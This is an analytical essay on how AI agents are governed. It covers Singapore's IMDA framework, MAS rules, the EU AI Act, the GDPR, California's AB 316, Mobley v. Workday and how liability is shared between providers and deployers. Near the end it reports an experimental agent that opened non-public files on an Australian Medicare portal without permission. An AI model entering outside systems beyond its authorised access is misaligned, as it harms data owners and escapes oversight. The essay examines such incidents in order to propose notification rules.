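For bought-in agents, IMDA advises deployers to set out duties on security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to ask for logs and separate credentials for each agent. A large bank can insist on these terms, but a furniture maker buying a standard product usually can't. Its realistic option is to follow another of IMDA's suggestions and give the agent less access. Even the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, by default confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that software.

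### Approval, testing and the people who use agents

IMDA wants a person to approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as a delivery route twice as long as normal. If the system cannot reach the approver, it should refuse the action. IMDA also advises deployers to check whether approval still works by tracking how often people overrule the agent and how long they take. The override rate is weak evidence by itself, as the WISeR example showed. A deployer could learn more by slipping known bad requests into the queue and counting how many the approvers catch.

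IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole sequence of steps before deployment, not only its final answer. Google and Singapore's government tried this with agents that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agents included personal details that the application did not need, which a check on whether the form was complete would have missed.

IMDA also wants changes to trigger a review, including model updates like the one behind the Californian payments. Organisations should tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Staff who work with agents need enough practice to keep their skills.

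The case studies show that companies can apply the advice, but they provide little evidence of whether it works, because the companies mostly describe their own systems. Cyber Sierra says its agents cut the time needed to fill in a security questionnaire from over 100 hours to 15 minutes, but gives no error rate. Stability Solutions runs 26 agents internally and gives the system access to as much information as possible, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege that IMDA recommends in the same document.

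### What gives the framework force

Compliance with IMDA's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. If the invoice agent leaks customers' bank details, the furniture maker has to answer under data protection law whether or not it followed the framework. A claimant could also cite the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

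Finance has stronger rules. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. They take effect in two phases, in October 2027 and October 2028. Institutions remain accountable for AI that a third party developed or operates, and should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a service if they cannot keep its risks within acceptable limits, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Each institution must also keep an inventory of its AI that names the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

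Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS considers compliance when it judges how risky an institution is. This gives banks a practical reason to comply, which a company that MAS does not supervise, such as a furniture maker, lacks. The guidelines cover all AI, and MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

Singapore may later make more of this compulsory. Tan Kiat How, another minister, told Parliament that existing rules apply to agents and that the government is reviewing how to strengthen them, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. The government is also considering whether the country will eventually need a national registry where companies could check each other's agents. An advisory of 6 November warns people who use agents privately that they may be liable for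 what the agents do, depending on the circumstances, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026).

### High-risk agents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its job. The list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, assessing a person's creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products also counts.

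The furniture maker's invoice agent would normally fall outside the high-risk list, as would Klarna's assistant while it answers questions about refunds. An agent that assessed whether Klarna's customers could afford a loan would be high-risk. Listed systems are exempt if they perform narrow or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence a decision, so an agent that only books interviews might be exempt. The exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people, such as an agent that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics.

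The provider has to make human oversight possible. Under Article 14, it must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk. An employer must tell workers before using such a system on them, and a deployer must tell job applicants when one is helping to make decisions about them.

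These duties suit a system that advises a person better than they suit one that acts. If a hiring agent rejects 2,000 people overnight, an overseer with full authority can reverse the rejections at nine the next morning, but some applicants may already have accepted other jobs. For such an agent, a power to override is much less useful than a rule that rejections need approval before they take effect.

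Deployers can also become providers by accident. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A manager could do this with a single request, by giving a general office agent 300 CVs and asking for the best ten. The company would then need technical documentation and risk management for a system it did not build. This is a strong reason to restrict what staff may ask general-purpose agents to do.

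None of the high-risk rules apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Once the rules apply, regulators will be able to fine companies that break them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

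An applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects would receive none of that money. The Act gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision, but compensation depends on other laws, such as national bans on discrimination. The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to claim damages for harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

An older European rule already covers many agents. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

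A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

An employer could try to evade a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "confirm" on every rejection. As with the clinicians who sign WISeR's refusals, the question is whether the person really decides. European data protection authorities have said that a token review is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

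In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also rejected an argument by SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness, that it only produced scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If a court applied the same reasoning to hiring, the supplier of a ranking that employers nearly always follow could be making decisions under Article 22, even though the employers reject the candidates.

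### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out an argument like the one the tribunal in *Moffatt* attributed to Air Canada, that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions.

AB 316 does not make the defendant automatically liable. Suppose an agent that manages an office building opens a sprinkler valve and floods the shop next door, ruining its stock. If the shopkeeper sues for negligence, she must still prove that the building's owner owed her a duty of care, was careless, and caused her loss by that carelessness. She might prove carelessness by showing that the owner let the agent open valves without any check on the water flow.

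Under AB 316, the owner can still produce evidence that the damage was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that others were at fault. If the owner tested the agent thoroughly and a faulty sensor misled it, the shopkeeper may lose her case. She may also struggle to find out what happened, because the owner and the supplier have the logs, and AB 316 does not address that problem.

The law covers both the developer and the user of the AI, so it does not settle how they should share the loss. The building's owner can still argue that the supplier's model was defective, and the supplier that the owner gave the model too much access.

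### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are considering that division in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a company whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that employers rejected him every time. In 2023 he sued Workday, which had never been his prospective employer, in federal court in California.

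Workday replied that it supplies tools and that its customers decide whom to hire. Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was one. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts on another's behalf, so it refers to Workday, not its software. Lin found it sufficient that Mobley alleged employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and passing others on. She dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency.

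In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that its customers' applicants received 1.1 billion rejections through its software during the relevant period. The decision was preliminary, so Workday could ask the court to reverse it after the two sides had exchanged evidence.

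Neither ruling established that Workday's software discriminated. In the first, the court had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and in the second it mainly asked whether the applicants were similar enough to sue together. But the 2024 ruling means that if an employer uses a supplier's hiring agent to reject applicants, the supplier may have to answer to those applicants directly, whatever its contract with the employer says.

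IMDA's framework includes Workday's newer Recruiter Agent as a case study. Workday tells users in its factsheets that the agent cannot make hiring decisions, and the agent gives reasons for its recommendations. That is good practice, but a factsheet cannot show how employers use the agent. If recruiters reject all low-ranked candidates without opening their files, the agent is in effect making those decisions.

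### Provider or deployer?

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, describes two views of who should make final decisions about an agent. In the first, the provider of the most capable models should have special authority because it sees their abilities and faults before anyone else. Wang attributes this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has argued for testing models and blocking the release of unsafe ones. In the second, the organisation that deploys the agent should decide because it knows the circumstances and bears the consequences.

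Wang mostly favours giving authority to deployers. A provider does not know a customer's contracts, its local law or who has to approve what, so it would have what he calls "authority without consequence". He accepts that providers should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but wants deployers to decide whether a particular payment or rejection may go ahead.

This division is sensible, though Wang has an interest in it. He works for a company, Ond Holdings, and ends by recommending a scheme for recording agents' actions that he draws from earlier work. He compares official frameworks and finds that those of Singapore and the American standards agency NIST lean towards deployers, while the EU's is mixed. His comparison doesn't show whether governments chose well.

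His argument is also about authority, and the party with authority over a decision may not be the one liable for it. A provider may have no say in whether an employer rejects an applicant, yet be the only company able to correct the model that recommended the rejection. The deployer also does not bear all the consequences, because an unlawful rejection harms the applicant first.

### Testing both views on a hiring agent

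Suppose a retailer buys a hiring agent and lets it reject applicants without human approval. Equally able groups of 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The agent passes 300 men and 180 women on to interview, so the women's success rate is 60% of the men's. American regulators treat anything under 80% as a warning sign. The agent marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which more of the women have because they took time off to raise children. A court finds the rejections unlawful, because the gaps have nothing to do with how well people do the job.

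If the retailer told the agent to reject anyone with a gap of more than a year, the retailer, as deployer, should answer for the rejections, because it chose the rule and could have dropped it. Holding only the provider responsible would let the retailer discriminate without answering for it, and would push the provider to monitor every instruction its customers give.

The result changes if the retailer gave neutral instructions and the model marked down the gaps by itself. The retailer could still have compared men's and women's success rates and switched the agent off. But the retailer could not have inspected the model to find the cause, or retrained it, and every other customer would have gone on using the same faulty agent.

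A small employer would struggle to detect the problem. If 20 men and 20 women applied, it would expect about six men and four women to pass, but in roughly a quarter of such rounds the women would do at least as well as the men by chance. A provider with 500 such customers would have 20,000 applications and would very probably detect the difference, if it may lawfully collect data on applicants' sex. Leaving all the responsibility with deployers would therefore give the provider little reason to look for the fault, even though it is best able to find it.

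The retailer should still be liable in this second case, because it decided that the agent could reject people without review and it is the only company the applicants know they dealt with. The fairest rule is to make the retailer liable to the applicants for every unlawful rejection, and the provider liable as well for faults in the model. The applicants could then claim from either company, and the two could dispute afterwards how to divide the compensation between them.

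Existing law comes close to this in some places.

| Place | The retailer | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Answers under general law and, once it is in force, the Workplace Fairness Act | Owes the retailer what their contract says |
| European Union | Answers under discrimination law and the GDPR now, and must meet Article 26 from December 2027 | Must design for oversight from December 2027, and may already be making decisions under Article 22 |
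| California | Answers for proven discrimination and cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy either, and may answer as the retailer's legal agent |

California's approach is the closest if the theory in *Mobley* survives. The EU divides the preventive work more clearly, but applicants must seek compensation elsewhere.

### Standards and certificates

Standards for agents are still at an early stage. Their main attraction is that a small employer with too few applicants to test a hiring agent, say 40, could rely on someone who has tested it on thousands of invented ones. According to Joshi and colleagues, NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. They also describe AIUC-1, a certification standard with requirements an auditor can check, such as preventing an agent from taking unauthorised actions.

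Joshi and colleagues object that such standards specify what a company must control but not how. For example, an auditor may confirm that a company has a policy against unauthorised payments even though nothing checks each payment against it. Joshi and colleagues have built software for such checks, so the criticism helps their own case, but it is fair. A certificate based on attempts to make the agent misbehave would be worth more than one based on documents.

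In October, Singapore's IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). It also published a starter kit for testing agents, which covers whether an agent kept to its permissions as well as whether it reached the right result, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. AsiaOne also reports that MAS is working with banks and AI companies on a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through.

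A certificate can also mislead. If an auditor tests the hiring agent in March and the provider changes the model in April, the certificate no longer describes the agent the employer is using. The certificate should therefore name the model version and lapse after a significant change. Even then, it would cover only what the provider controls. It would not protect applicants if a retailer told a well-tested agent to reject people with gaps in their employment.

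### The duty to tell outsiders

In the situations described so far, the harmed person knew that something had happened. In June 2026, however, an experimental OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The Business Times calls this the first known case of AI hacking a government network.

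Data breach laws deal badly with such a case because they mostly place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data. Australia's scheme requires an organisation to notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause them serious harm. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach. But a portal's operator cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The company whose agent got in may be the only one that knows, and these laws do not clearly require it to tell the operator.

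Newer AI laws only partly fill the gap. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, but not to the owner of the system that an agent entered. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents to a state office, but it is aimed at catastrophic risks and would probably not cover an agent opening some files. Reid and colleagues note that no existing actor is responsible for some risks between organisations, and this seems to be one of those risks.

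A simple rule would require an agent's operator to tell the owner of an outside system within 72 hours of finding out that the agent had entered it without permission. The operator would not have to know by then which files the agent had opened. The owner needs the early warning to preserve its logs, fix the weakness that let the agent in and decide whether to notify the people whose data is in the files.

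Companies could object that early notices will often be wrong and will invite lawsuits. The more serious danger is that a company might search its logs less carefully if everything it finds must be reported. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by also requiring companies to keep and review their logs, and by punishing late notices more severely than mistaken ones. The deadline should run from when the company had good reason to suspect an intrusion, so that it gains nothing by delaying its investigation.

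In October Teo said that no Singaporean agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent. That is limited reassurance, because the Australian government could have said the same before September. IMDA advises deployers to set up ways of reporting an agent's failures, but sets no deadline for telling an outside organisation. IMDA could add a deadline to the next version of the framework without waiting for a new law.
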